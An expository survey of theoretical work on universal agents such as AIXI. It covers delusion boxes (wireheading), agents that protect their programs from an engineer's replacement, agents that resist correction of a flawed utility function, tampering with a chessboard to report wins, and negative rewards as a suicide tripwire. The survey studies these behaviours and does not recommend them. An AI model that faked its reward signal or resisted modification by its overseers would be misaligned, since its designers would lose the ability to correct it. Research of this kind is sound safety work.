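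The word "consistently" in Statement 4 allows for experiments. While a knowledge-seeking agent is unsure whether the box exists, programming it to output a constant is a good test, so the agent has reason to run it. Once the agent has learned what the box does, it will stop using it. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent, which starts without knowledge of the environment, to end up behaving the same way, but they did not prove it.

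Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeker is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed, and that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Immunity to one kind of failure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, while designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot, for example, would study how stains form but have no reason to remove them. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds that knowledge-seekers could take "unintended instrumental actions", which are harmful steps towards an agent's goal, such as taking resources from people to increase its own computing power.

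### When noise counts as knowledge

Statement 4 also depends on what the box can do. Hibbard points out that it holds if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and if the agent cannot predict its environment. Ring and Orseau's box meets the first condition because it is defined as a deterministic function from observations to observations. If the box could instead output each of *N* possible pictures with equal probability, the sum of squares would be 1/*N*, its lowest possible value, and the knowledge-seeker would spend its life looking at random pictures from the box.

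A random source in the ordinary world would have the same effect. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the original agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau conceded that one could call this self-delusion.

The mistake comes from how the theory represents chance. The agent treats a random world as a mixture of deterministic ones, each with its own fixed list of future coin tosses. Every toss therefore eliminates half of the lists, and the agent's utility goes up, although all it has learned is how the coin fell. An agent can avoid this if its hypotheses may themselves be random. Each hypothesis ν then gives a probability ν(*e*) to every possible observation *e*, and the agent holds it with a weight $w_\nu$. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, separates the two causes of unpredictability in the agent's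 overall forecast ξ:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

An observation can be hard to predict because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true or because the world is noisy. The weights $w_\nu$ represent the uncertainty, and the probabilities ν(*e*) represent the noise. In a deterministic world every ν(*e*) is 0 or 1, so all the unpredictability comes from uncertainty, and an agent that seeks out surprises is also seeking knowledge. In a noisy world some surprises come from the noise, so seeking surprises is no longer the same as seeking knowledge.

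Aslanides compares three knowledge-seekers. The Square agent has the utility −ξ(*e*), and its expected utility is the sum of squares again, with a minus sign. The Shannon agent, named after the founder of information theory, has the utility −log ξ(*e*), which grows without limit as an observation becomes less likely. Both depend only on ξ, so neither can tell uncertainty from noise. The third is the Kullback-Leibler agent, which takes its name from a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that it does not treat noise as information. Its utility is the fall in the entropy of its own beliefs, where entropy measures in bits how widely the agent's belief is spread over the hypotheses. The expected fall is

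$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_{e} \nu(e)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If every hypothesis gives an observation the same probability, then ν(*e*) equals ξ(*e*), so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The agent therefore gains something only when its hypotheses disagree about what it will see.

Suppose an agent can look at a wall that it knows is blank, at a detuned television that shows one of 16 equally likely patterns, or behind a door. It has two equally likely hypotheses, that the room behind the door is empty and that the room contains a chair. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

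| Where the agent looks | Shannon agent | Square agent | Kullback-Leibler agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Detuned television | 4 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Behind the door | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The Shannon and Square agents choose the television, and will choose it again at the next step, because its patterns never become easier to predict. The Kullback-Leibler agent opens the door instead.

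Aslanides ran this contest in "Hooked on noise", an experiment in AIXIjs, a program that runs small approximations of universal agents in a web browser. The agents lived on a ten-by-ten grid. Aslanides placed a square next to their starting point that emitted random observations. These came from a set so large that each observation was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored the grid normally. Since Aslanides built the grid to trap the first two agents, the experiment confirms how the trap works but doesn't show how often an agent would meet one.

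A second experiment had no planted noise source, but one square gave a reward at random on 75% of steps. Aslanides measured the share of reachable squares that each agent visited in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. When the agents had separate beliefs about each square, the Kullback-Leibler agent visited 98.8% of them, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's low score partly to its unlimited utility, which makes it seek very unlikely events and disrupts the approximate planning method that all three agents used.

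All three agents explored less of the grid when they knew its layout from the start and were unsure only of where the reward was. The Kullback-Leibler agent visited 77.2% of the squares, and the other two about 66%. Once the Kullback-Leibler agent had found the reward, it had nothing left to learn, so it valued every action equally and wandered at random. The other two stayed on the reward square, the only remaining source of randomness. Even a well-designed knowledge-seeker therefore seeks information only about what its prior leaves uncertain.

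An agent with a universal prior can never settle some questions. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

The Kullback-Leibler formula also deals with Hibbard's objection about a box that tosses coins. Once the agent knows how such a box works, every hypothesis about the inner environment gives the random pictures the same probabilities, so the expected gain from watching them is zero and the agent does better to look at the world. Orseau and colleagues also report that the agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI in general does not.

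This curiosity does not protect an agent that also seeks reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013 to fix AIXI's failure to explore. BayesExp normally seeks reward, but whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks towards zero over time, it follows the Kullback-Leibler agent's plan for a while. These bursts of exploration would make BayesExp more likely than AIXI to discover a delusion box, and between them it would have the same reason to use the box as any reward-seeker.

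The table describes the four agents as Ring and Orseau defined them. It does not cover the case where something in the world can destroy the agent, which changes how all four behave.

| Agent | Does it use the box? | Why? | Does it blind itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes, at the latest when P(DB) exceeds 1/(2 − r̄) | The box can supply a reward of 1 at every step | No, because it needs to change only the reward |
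| Goal-seeking | Yes, at the latest when P(DB) exceeds 2 to the power $\lvert o^+\rvert$ − ℓ | Faking the observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal | Yes, unless the goal concerns only part of the observation |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes, once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight | It can predict its own output without error | Yes, completely |
| Knowledge-seeking | Only to find out how it works, provided the box cannot produce random output | The box's output cannot rule out hypotheses about the inner environment | No |

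## What does the agent do once the box gives it maximum reward?

A reward-seeker that has loaded the right program into its delusion box receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. In *The Wirehead Problem*, an essay on machine intelligence, Tyler warns against assuming that such an agent will then sit still. Heroin addicts, for example, have short-circuited their pleasure centres but still need money for the next dose, which can lead to crime and violence.

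The agent described so far does not need to protect the box or itself, because nothing in the world can stop the box or change the agent. Every ordinary action brings the same reward, so the tie-breaking rule picks one. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment, which can then rewrite it. They argue that the reward-seeker then behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival.

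### An agent that the world can rewrite

The result is a fully modifiable agent. Its program is text in the inner environment, and at every step an oracle, an infinitely fast device outside the environment, runs that text on the history. The world therefore cannot slow the agent down or cut its power, and can harm it only by changing the text.

The agent's action now has three parts, $\langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's next program. The inner environment receives the ordinary action and the proposal. It returns an observation, which passes through the box, and the program $c_t$ that will run at the next step. $c_t$ may be the proposed program or something quite different. The box does not act on $c_t$, so the agent cannot deceive itself about which program it is running.

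The original program, $c_0$, takes the action with the highest value, but the definition of value has changed:

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',\,c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\Big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t\big(h', c(h')\big)\Big], \qquad h' = hao \qquad (4)$$

Equation (3) assumed that the agent would choose the best action at every later step. In equation (4), the next action is *c*(*h′*), the one chosen by whatever program is in place at that point. To evaluate a future in which a stupid program has taken over, the agent works out what that program would do and scores the results by its own utility function.

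Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal, because their environment can make them unable to pursue their utility. An engineer who uploads new control software to the cleaning robot kills it in this sense, even though the machine keeps moving.

An environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So when the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

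### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau compare the four agents with a fifth, the survival agent, to see how mortality affects them. The survival agent's utility is 1 at every step on which its original program is intact ($c_t = c_0$) and 0 otherwise. Its horizon function is the same as the reward-seeker's.

A survival agent can be complex. Orseau and Ring later imagined one living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its utility is 1 as long as one pattern of cells, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent may need to learn a lot about the grid to dodge them.

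The survival agent generally has no use for the delusion box, because its utility depends on its program, which the box cannot falsify. Setting the box to a constant output would only hide information about threats. There are exceptions, such as a world that rewrites any agent that doesn't use the box.

### Why the reward-seeker acts like a survival agent

In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward-seeker and the optimal survival agent, which both know the true environment, are equivalent under two conditions:

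- Only two programs can ever run: the original and a simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, tells the box to output 0, and proposes itself as the next program.
- The part of the observation that isn't the reward has room for everything the inner environment emits, including the true reward. The agent can therefore set its reward to 1 and still see the world.

Both agents weight future steps in the same way, so they will make the same choices if their utilities agree at every step. The original program knows about the box, so whenever it chooses the action, it loads the constant 1 and receives a reward of 1. It would not be optimal if it received less. When the simpleton chooses the action, the box outputs 0 and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is running, and the agent's total future reward is the number of steps for which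 that program will run.

To collect the reward, the agent needs only the part of its action that programs the box. It can use the ordinary part, and all its planning, to keep its program in place. A cleaning robot in this position would ignore stains but try to learn when the engineer is due, because the engineer might change the program. The agent resembles the survival agent only in this protective behaviour, since the survival agent does not care what its reward is and has no reason to set it to 1.

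The definition of the survival agent uses $c_t$, the program in place at the end of step *t*, but the argument for Statement 6 uses $c_{t-1}$, the program that chose the action at step *t*. The table shows this small mismatch when the world installs the simpleton during step 5.

| Step | Program that chose the action | Program at the end of the step | Reward-seeker's reward | Survival agent's utility |
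|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | original | original | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | original | simpleton | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | simpleton | simpleton | 0 | 0 |

The reward lags one step behind survival, so a reward-seeker that looks *m* steps ahead acts exactly like a survival agent that looks *m* − 1 steps ahead. This difference matters only for very short-sighted agents. A reward-seeker that counts only the present step receives a reward of 1 whatever happens to its program afterwards, so it has no reason to protect the program, whereas a survival agent with the same horizon does.

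### Does the agent want to survive?

The agent protects its code only because the simpleton would set the box to 0 and so lower its reward. If the replacement program instead always told the box to output a reward of 1, the reward would be 1 at every step whichever program ran, all futures would have the same value, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code. If the engineer's new software kept the box at maximum reward, the robot would neither resist the upload nor ask for it.

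The drive doesn't fade gradually as the replacement improves. Suppose the replacement always yields a reward of *s*. The reward at step *t* is then

$$r_t = s + (1-s)\,[c_{t-1}=c_0]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the original program was running and 0 if not. For any *s* below 1, the agent maximises this sum by keeping the original program running for as many steps as possible. A replacement that yields 0.99 therefore produces the same behaviour as one that yields 0. The agent will go to any lengths for the missing 0.01, because the box pays 1 whatever it does with its ordinary actions, and protecting itself costs nothing.

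A learning agent would rarely be exactly indifferent to having its software replaced. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the new software will fail to keep the box at 1, it expects a reward of 0.999 after the replacement and has a reason to resist. It would welcome the replacement if it expected the new software to be more reliable than the old. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximiser accepts a bargain of this type, agreeing to become a simpleton because the payoff is high enough.

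The exact equivalence also fails when the possible replacement programs yield different rewards. Suppose one plan has a 10% risk that the agent is replaced by a program that yields 0, and another has a 20% risk that it is replaced by a program that yields 0.9. The expected loss per step after replacement is 0.1 under the first plan and 0.02 under the second. The reward-seeker takes the second plan, and the survival agent takes the first because it regards both replacements as equally bad.

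Ring and Orseau present Statement 6 as a special case of a broader claim that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box can behave "precisely like survival agents" under reasonable circumstances. "Precisely" is too strong, but the general tendency is plausible because most changes people would make to a robot that had stopped cleaning would lower its reward.

### What happens to an agent that is still learning?

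Statement 6 covers only agents that know their environment. Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly, and that their behaviour should become identical in the limit. They offer no proof, and their Statement 5, that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, gives a reason for doubt.

One example is a world with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's program alone. Action 0 makes the world delete the program for one step and restore it on the next, so the agent loses one step's utility. The agent's history survives, so it can learn from this punishment, and after enough of it the agent never tries action 0 again. But the real world might behave this way only until the agent's last attempt. After that, action 0 might be the only protection against permanent deletion, and the agent wouldn't find out because it no longer tries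 that action.

The technique comes from *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010), which used it against AIXI. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

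At the start, never trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5 and trying it once is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give reward has fallen to 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops trying, even if the rewards would have started at step 101.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to give up exploring, because they proved that the alternative is worse. If an agent explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it will be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. Such an agent can never rule out that one more attempt at some plan will bring maximum reward for ever, so it keeps trying every plan. If one of those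 plans has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. A delusion box that nobody can take away is such a heaven. However, Cohen and colleagues add that the best-known exploring agents, including BayesExp and the one based on Thompson sampling, keep trying everything even when a heaven is within reach. A reward-seeker that explored in one of these ways would occasionally leave a working box to test other actions, until one of them destroyed the agent or none could.

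Neither outcome resembles the behavior of the optimal survival agent, which avoids fatal actions because it knows them in advance. A learner cannot find out which actions are fatal by trial and error, since it gets no second attempt after a permanent replacement. It has to infer the danger from safer evidence, such as what happened to other robots.

Even convergence to optimal behaviour in the limit would not show that an agent had protected itself. Lattimore and Hutter point out that long-run optimality is usually defined relative to the situation an agent has reached. An agent trapped in an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. In the same way, a learner whose program the world had permanently replaced could match the optimal agent in the limit.

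### The dilemma of the agents that blind themselves

The reward-seeker can watch for threats while it uses the box, but the prediction-seeker cannot, because it has to replace its whole observation to avoid errors. Ring and Orseau consider a version in which the simpleton makes the box pass the real observations through unchanged. In a complex world this leads to many wrong predictions, whereas the original program can use the box to predict correctly forever. The prediction-seeker therefore has a reason to protect its program, and its optimal version behaves much like a survival agent. Since that version knows the environment, it knows when the engineer will arrive even if it sees only black pictures.

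A learning prediction-seeker faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to live longer, but taking in that information causes prediction errors and may be dangerous. They suspect that the agent will still find the box appealing.

How often the agent looks at the real world depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose 100 steps remain and one look causes one wrong prediction. If the look reveals a threat the agent can avoid, the agent may save up to 99 correct predictions. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the probability of finding such a threat is greater than about 1%.

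The agent can also use the box to avoid much of the dilemma. It can program the box to output a black picture when the real picture shows an empty room and a white picture when somebody is standing at the door. The agent then predicts black every time and makes one error when somebody comes. This works only if the agent has already learned what danger looks like. The danger must also be visible in a single observation, because the box's program receives only the current one.

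The goal-seeker has a similar conflict, but Ring and Orseau think its behaviour depends heavily on the goal. They suggest two likely courses. The agent may first look for a "safe state" in the inner environment, where it can use the box for long enough to fake its goal. It could get there by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it may pursue the real goal without the box, although dangers along the way could push it back towards faking.

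The agent's horizon function discourages a long search for safety. The cleaning robot needs three steps to fake its pictures, and each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If it starts at once and has a probability *q* of finishing before anyone interferes, its plan is worth *q*/8. If it first moves to a shelter one step away, where it is sure to finish, the plan is worth 1/16. The shelter is better only if *q* is below one half, and for a shelter ten steps away *q* must be below 1/1,024. If each step reduced the goal's value by only 1%, the robot would go to the distant shelter whenever *q* was below about 0.9.

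The goal-seeker also has no reason to protect its program after it reaches its goal, because every later step has a utility of 0. The robot needs to survive for only three steps. The paper is therefore too broad in concluding that the goal-seeker, like the other two users of the box, becomes a "mere" survival agent.

### The knowledge-seeker takes risks

The knowledge-seeker must also protect its program, because it can keep choosing informative actions only while it remains intelligent. Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but according to Statement 7, the optimal knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent.

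They argue this through a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent whose utility is 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. They assume that after a modification the agent receives only a predictable 0. To be surprised, then, the agent must still have its original program. But having its original program does not guarantee a surprise, because an intact agent in a dull place predicts everything correctly. Survival is necessary for utility but not sufficient, whereas for the reward-seeker with a box it is both. (The paper attaches these two reasons to the wrong directions of its logical equivalence, but the slip does not affect the conclusion.)

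The knowledge-seeker's choice also depends on what is assumed to follow a modification. If the replacement were an equally good investigator, the history would become just as informative, and the knowledge-seeker would have no reason to avoid the modification.

Suppose a surprise-seeker has ten steps left and can spend them in a shelter or in an open field. In the shelter its program cannot be changed, but it will be surprised only once. In the field every step surprises it, but after each step there is a 5% chance that the world replaces it with a simpleton. The expected number of surprises in the field is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8, so the surprise-seeker chooses the field. The survival agent stays in the shelter.

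## Would the agent rewrite its own program or let itself be ended?

A surprise-seeker that stays in the open field risks having the world replace its program. An agent that can propose its own next program may also replace itself on purpose. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the companion to the delusion-box paper, examines this choice through a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, whichever you choose, but will leave you as intelligent as a stone. There is also a small chance that the operation will go wrong.

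### Which agents accept the gambit?

The simpleton gambit rewards an agent for turning itself into a simpleton, so the environment must be able to check the agent's program. Orseau and Ring therefore gave the environment read-only access to that program. The environment can then give a reward of 1 at every step where the program is a simpleton's. In Hutter's original theory, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so an intelligent agent could collect the reward by acting like a simpleton without becoming one.

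Suppose the cleaning robot averages a reward of 0.4 per step by honest work. If it accepts the offer, it becomes a simpleton, which receives 1 at every step if the offer is genuine and 0 if it isn't. Accepting is therefore worth *p* per step on average, where *p* is the probability that the offer is genuine, so the robot accepts when *p* is greater than 0.4. The same robot would try a possible delusion box even with a 0.7% chance that it works, because a failed trial loses only one step. The gambit can't be tried first, since, according to LessWrong, an agent that accepts by mistake can take no further action to recover. If *p* is 0.95 and 100 steps remain, the robot expects 95 from accepting and 40 from refusing, so it accepts, with a 5% chance of getting nothing.

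The other agents' choices follow from their utility functions. A goal-seeker accepts if the operation would bring the observations it wants sooner than its own efforts would, since it has no use for intelligence once it has reached its goal. A prediction-seeker accepts if the world will be easy to predict afterwards. A knowledge-seeker accepts only if the world would then send it more informative observations than it could find for itself. The survival agent refuses even the offer of immortality, because the operation would replace its original program. A reward-seeker with a working delusion box also refuses if it has any doubt about the offer, because it already receives a reward of 1 at every step.

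### When would an agent change its own goal?

Instead of accepting the gambit, which would preserve its goal but take away its intelligence, an agent might stay intelligent and change its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. For example, the robot could edit its utility function so that every floor counts as clean. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would avoid such changes, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it.

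Hibbard turned a version of this argument into a proof, Proposition 4. Hibbard's agent is a policy π that takes a history *h* and returns both an action *a′* and the policy π′ that will run next. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h)$$

$$v(\pi,ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The agent π\* always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. Proposition 4 establishes that π\* will always choose itself as the next policy, under three assumptions:

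- The discount γ is the same at every step.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain in value.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that after some history π\* could gain by switching to another policy π′. The value of an action is an average over possible observations, so after at least one of them π′ must be worth more than π\*. Both policies receive the same utility for that moment, so the difference must come from what they choose next. But π\* chooses the best available pair of action and next policy, so π′ cannot choose a better one.

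Each assumption excludes a case in which an agent has reason to change its program, or at least no reason not to. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker breaks the assumption about discounting because it gives equal weight to a fixed number of steps ahead, and this window moves forward with time. Suppose the robot counts the present step and the next two. At step 3 it can take a reward of 0.5 at once or wait for a reward of 1 at step 4. At step 1 it counts only steps 1 to 3, so it wants to take the 0.5. By step 3 it will count steps 3 to 5, so it will wait. A robot that foresees this at step 1 gains 0.5 by replacing itself with a program that doesn't wait.

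In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment reads the agent's program and rewards the agent for changing it, which violates the assumption about access. Without the rule that the agent changes its program only for a strict gain, a goal-seeker that has already reached its goal might install any program, because it values them all equally.

Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs about the world under Proposition 4. It learns a better model by looking back over its history, and the ordinary equations already include that kind of learning. It cannot judge a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so.

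### Three ways to score a changed self

Hibbard showed that a policy that never modifies itself is among the best available, which leaves open whether other equally good policies might do damage. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller answer by distinguishing three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present program will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but works out what its changed self would actually do.

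Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and averages a reward of 0.4 per step by playing properly, so playing on is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. Suppose also that an agent whose utility is always 1 would play carelessly and earn no further chess rewards. The three agents then value the command differently.

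| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either program, with the same result | 4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present program | 4 | 4 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed program | 4 | 0.4 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command, since a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10, the highest possible total. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous case, because the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility. A milder possibility, they say, is that it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

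The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who treat the agent as separate from its world typically build ignorant agents. AIXI's equations also separate the two.

The realistic agent refuses to submit the command, because it would still earn 0.4 for its current move but lose all later rewards. The agents that Orseau and Ring studied, and those that Hibbard studied, are realistic agents, including the one in equation (4).

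Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Their agent gives every possible observation a probability above 0, so a successor policy that would act suboptimally after even one observation is worth strictly less than one that wouldn't, and the agent never selects it. This holds however the agent breaks ties, so the proof doesn't need Hibbard's rule about strict gains. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to its utility function.

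The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might act badly after a history that its own actions rule out. The guarantee also relies on Everitt and colleagues' assumptions that the agent knows what each self-modification will do and that its observations don't depend on its program. The second assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit, as Hibbard's does.

A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its utility function over time, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. If it can edit its own code, it may also remove any exploration rule that lowers its expected utility, such as Thompson sampling, one of the proposed fixes for AIXI's failure to explore.

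Perfect optimisation also matters to the proof. Suppose that each program in a line of successors cannot detect a 1% loss and accepts a replacement worth 1% less than itself. The hundredth replacement is then worth about 37% of the original. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the same model to agents with limited rationality, which can make such errors.

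### Why proof does not keep a Gödel machine out of the box

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the realistic agent's standard through formal proof. It must prove that any rewrite of its code, including its goal, is useful before making the change. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a rewrite of the utility function must be useful "according to the present utility function". A chess-playing Gödel machine would therefore keep its goal, for the same reason as the realistic agent.

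An agent that can rewrite its own program has to reason about programs that reason as it does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that approve a self-modification only if they can prove that it is good. Logic limits how far a system can reason about itself. Reasoning that is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may lead the agent to approve obviously bad changes, while reasoning that is too weak prevents it from approving even obviously good ones.

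Even a Gödel machine free of these problems would use a delusion box. It needs a proof only to change its own code, and programming the box is an ordinary action that leaves that code unchanged. If the machine had to rewrite itself to use the box, the inequality in Statement 1 would probably provide the required proof.

Everitt and colleagues have the same reservation about their own theorem. The theorem shows that the chess agent will not change its utility function, but the agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. The Gödel machine and the realistic agent protect the rule that turns observations into utility, but have no reason to protect the observations.

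### Does AIXI expect to die?

So far the agent has always received another observation, even after something has replaced its program. AIXI's prior also allows for observations to end, because it includes programs that stop producing output at some point, for instance by falling into an endless loop. Theorists cannot filter out all of these programs.

Suppose that after history *h* and action *a*, programs that would output a clean floor hold 60% of the remaining weight, and programs that would output a stain hold 30%. The last 10% belongs to programs that will never output anything again. The probabilities of the possible observations then add up to 0.9 instead of 1. A belief of this kind is called a semimeasure, and its shortfall is

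$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. An agent chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if no observation arrives, it never acts again. This differs from the death of a fully modifiable agent, whose machine keeps running under another program.

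Martin and colleagues proved that the agent values such a world the same as a world with a trap. The trap world always produces an observation, but with probability *L* the agent falls into a state where every later reward is 0. The two worlds have the same value because missing rewards and rewards of 0 both add nothing to the total. AIXI therefore treats death as worth 0, although its definition doesn't mention death.

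Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the range of the other rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot expects a reward of 0.4 at every step and has a button that would end its existence at once. If its weights on future steps add up to 1, working is worth 0.4 and pressing the button is worth 0, so it keeps working. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, working is worth −0.6 and pressing the button is still worth 0, so the robot presses it.

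In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the agent's choices, because it lowers the total reward of every possible future by the same amount. Here, the future that follows the button contains no rewards, so its total stays the same.

Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as it has an alternative with a value other than 0. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They conclude that the reward range determines how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself.

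The first half of the result covers only certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still risk dying. Suppose the robot could earn 1 per step by working on a roof, with a 5% chance at each step of dying before it collects that step's reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the roof is worth about 0.90 and the safe floor 0.4, so the robot goes onto the roof.

For an agent with negative rewards, the best reward a delusion box can supply is 0, which is also the value of death. An agent that is certain the box will work has no preference between using it forever and pressing the button. If it has any doubt, it prefers the button.

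Martin and colleagues suggest giving an agent a negative reward range as a safeguard, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other tripwires, this one needs no explicit condition that the agent must not violate. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that providing it with a safe way to destroy itself is hard. An agent that found a delusion box first could also use it to raise its reward to 0, which would remove its reason to die.

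### Why a surviving learner grows more confident

A learning agent has to estimate how dangerous its world is from biased evidence, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to two worlds that produce the same observations, except that one is safe and the other has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous world, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. The probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls to about 26% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50.

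The agent's calculations are correct. In the dangerous world only about one agent in 200 survives for 50 steps, but every survivor becomes almost certain that it is safe. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. They proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it follows tends to 0, whether or not the world is dangerous. The more danger the agent has survived, the more its behaviour may differ from that of an agent that knows the truth. For example, it might go onto the roof when the informed agent would stay on the floor.

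Martin and colleagues argue that AIXI can learn that it will live forever without concluding that it can't die. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, and its belief that a jump might kill it can remain strong.

### Is the shortfall death or ignorance?

Death is only one interpretation of the missing probability. A program that stops producing output may only have stopped making predictions, which leaves open whether the agent survives. Wyeth and Hutter developed this interpretation in December 2025, treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then holds a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures.

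To compare actions, the agent needs a single number from this set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. Here it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The ignorance reading then gives the same values as the death reading, so AIXI behaves the same way under both.

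The two readings differ when 0 is not the lowest possible reward. Under the ignorance reading, a robot with rewards from −1 to 0 assumes that the button leads to −1 at every later step. Working is worth −0.6, so the robot doesn't press the button.

In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action that gives reward 1 and a risky action that gives reward 2. Each risky action has a ½ probability of ending the output before its reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Under the death reading, always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the agent chooses the safe action.

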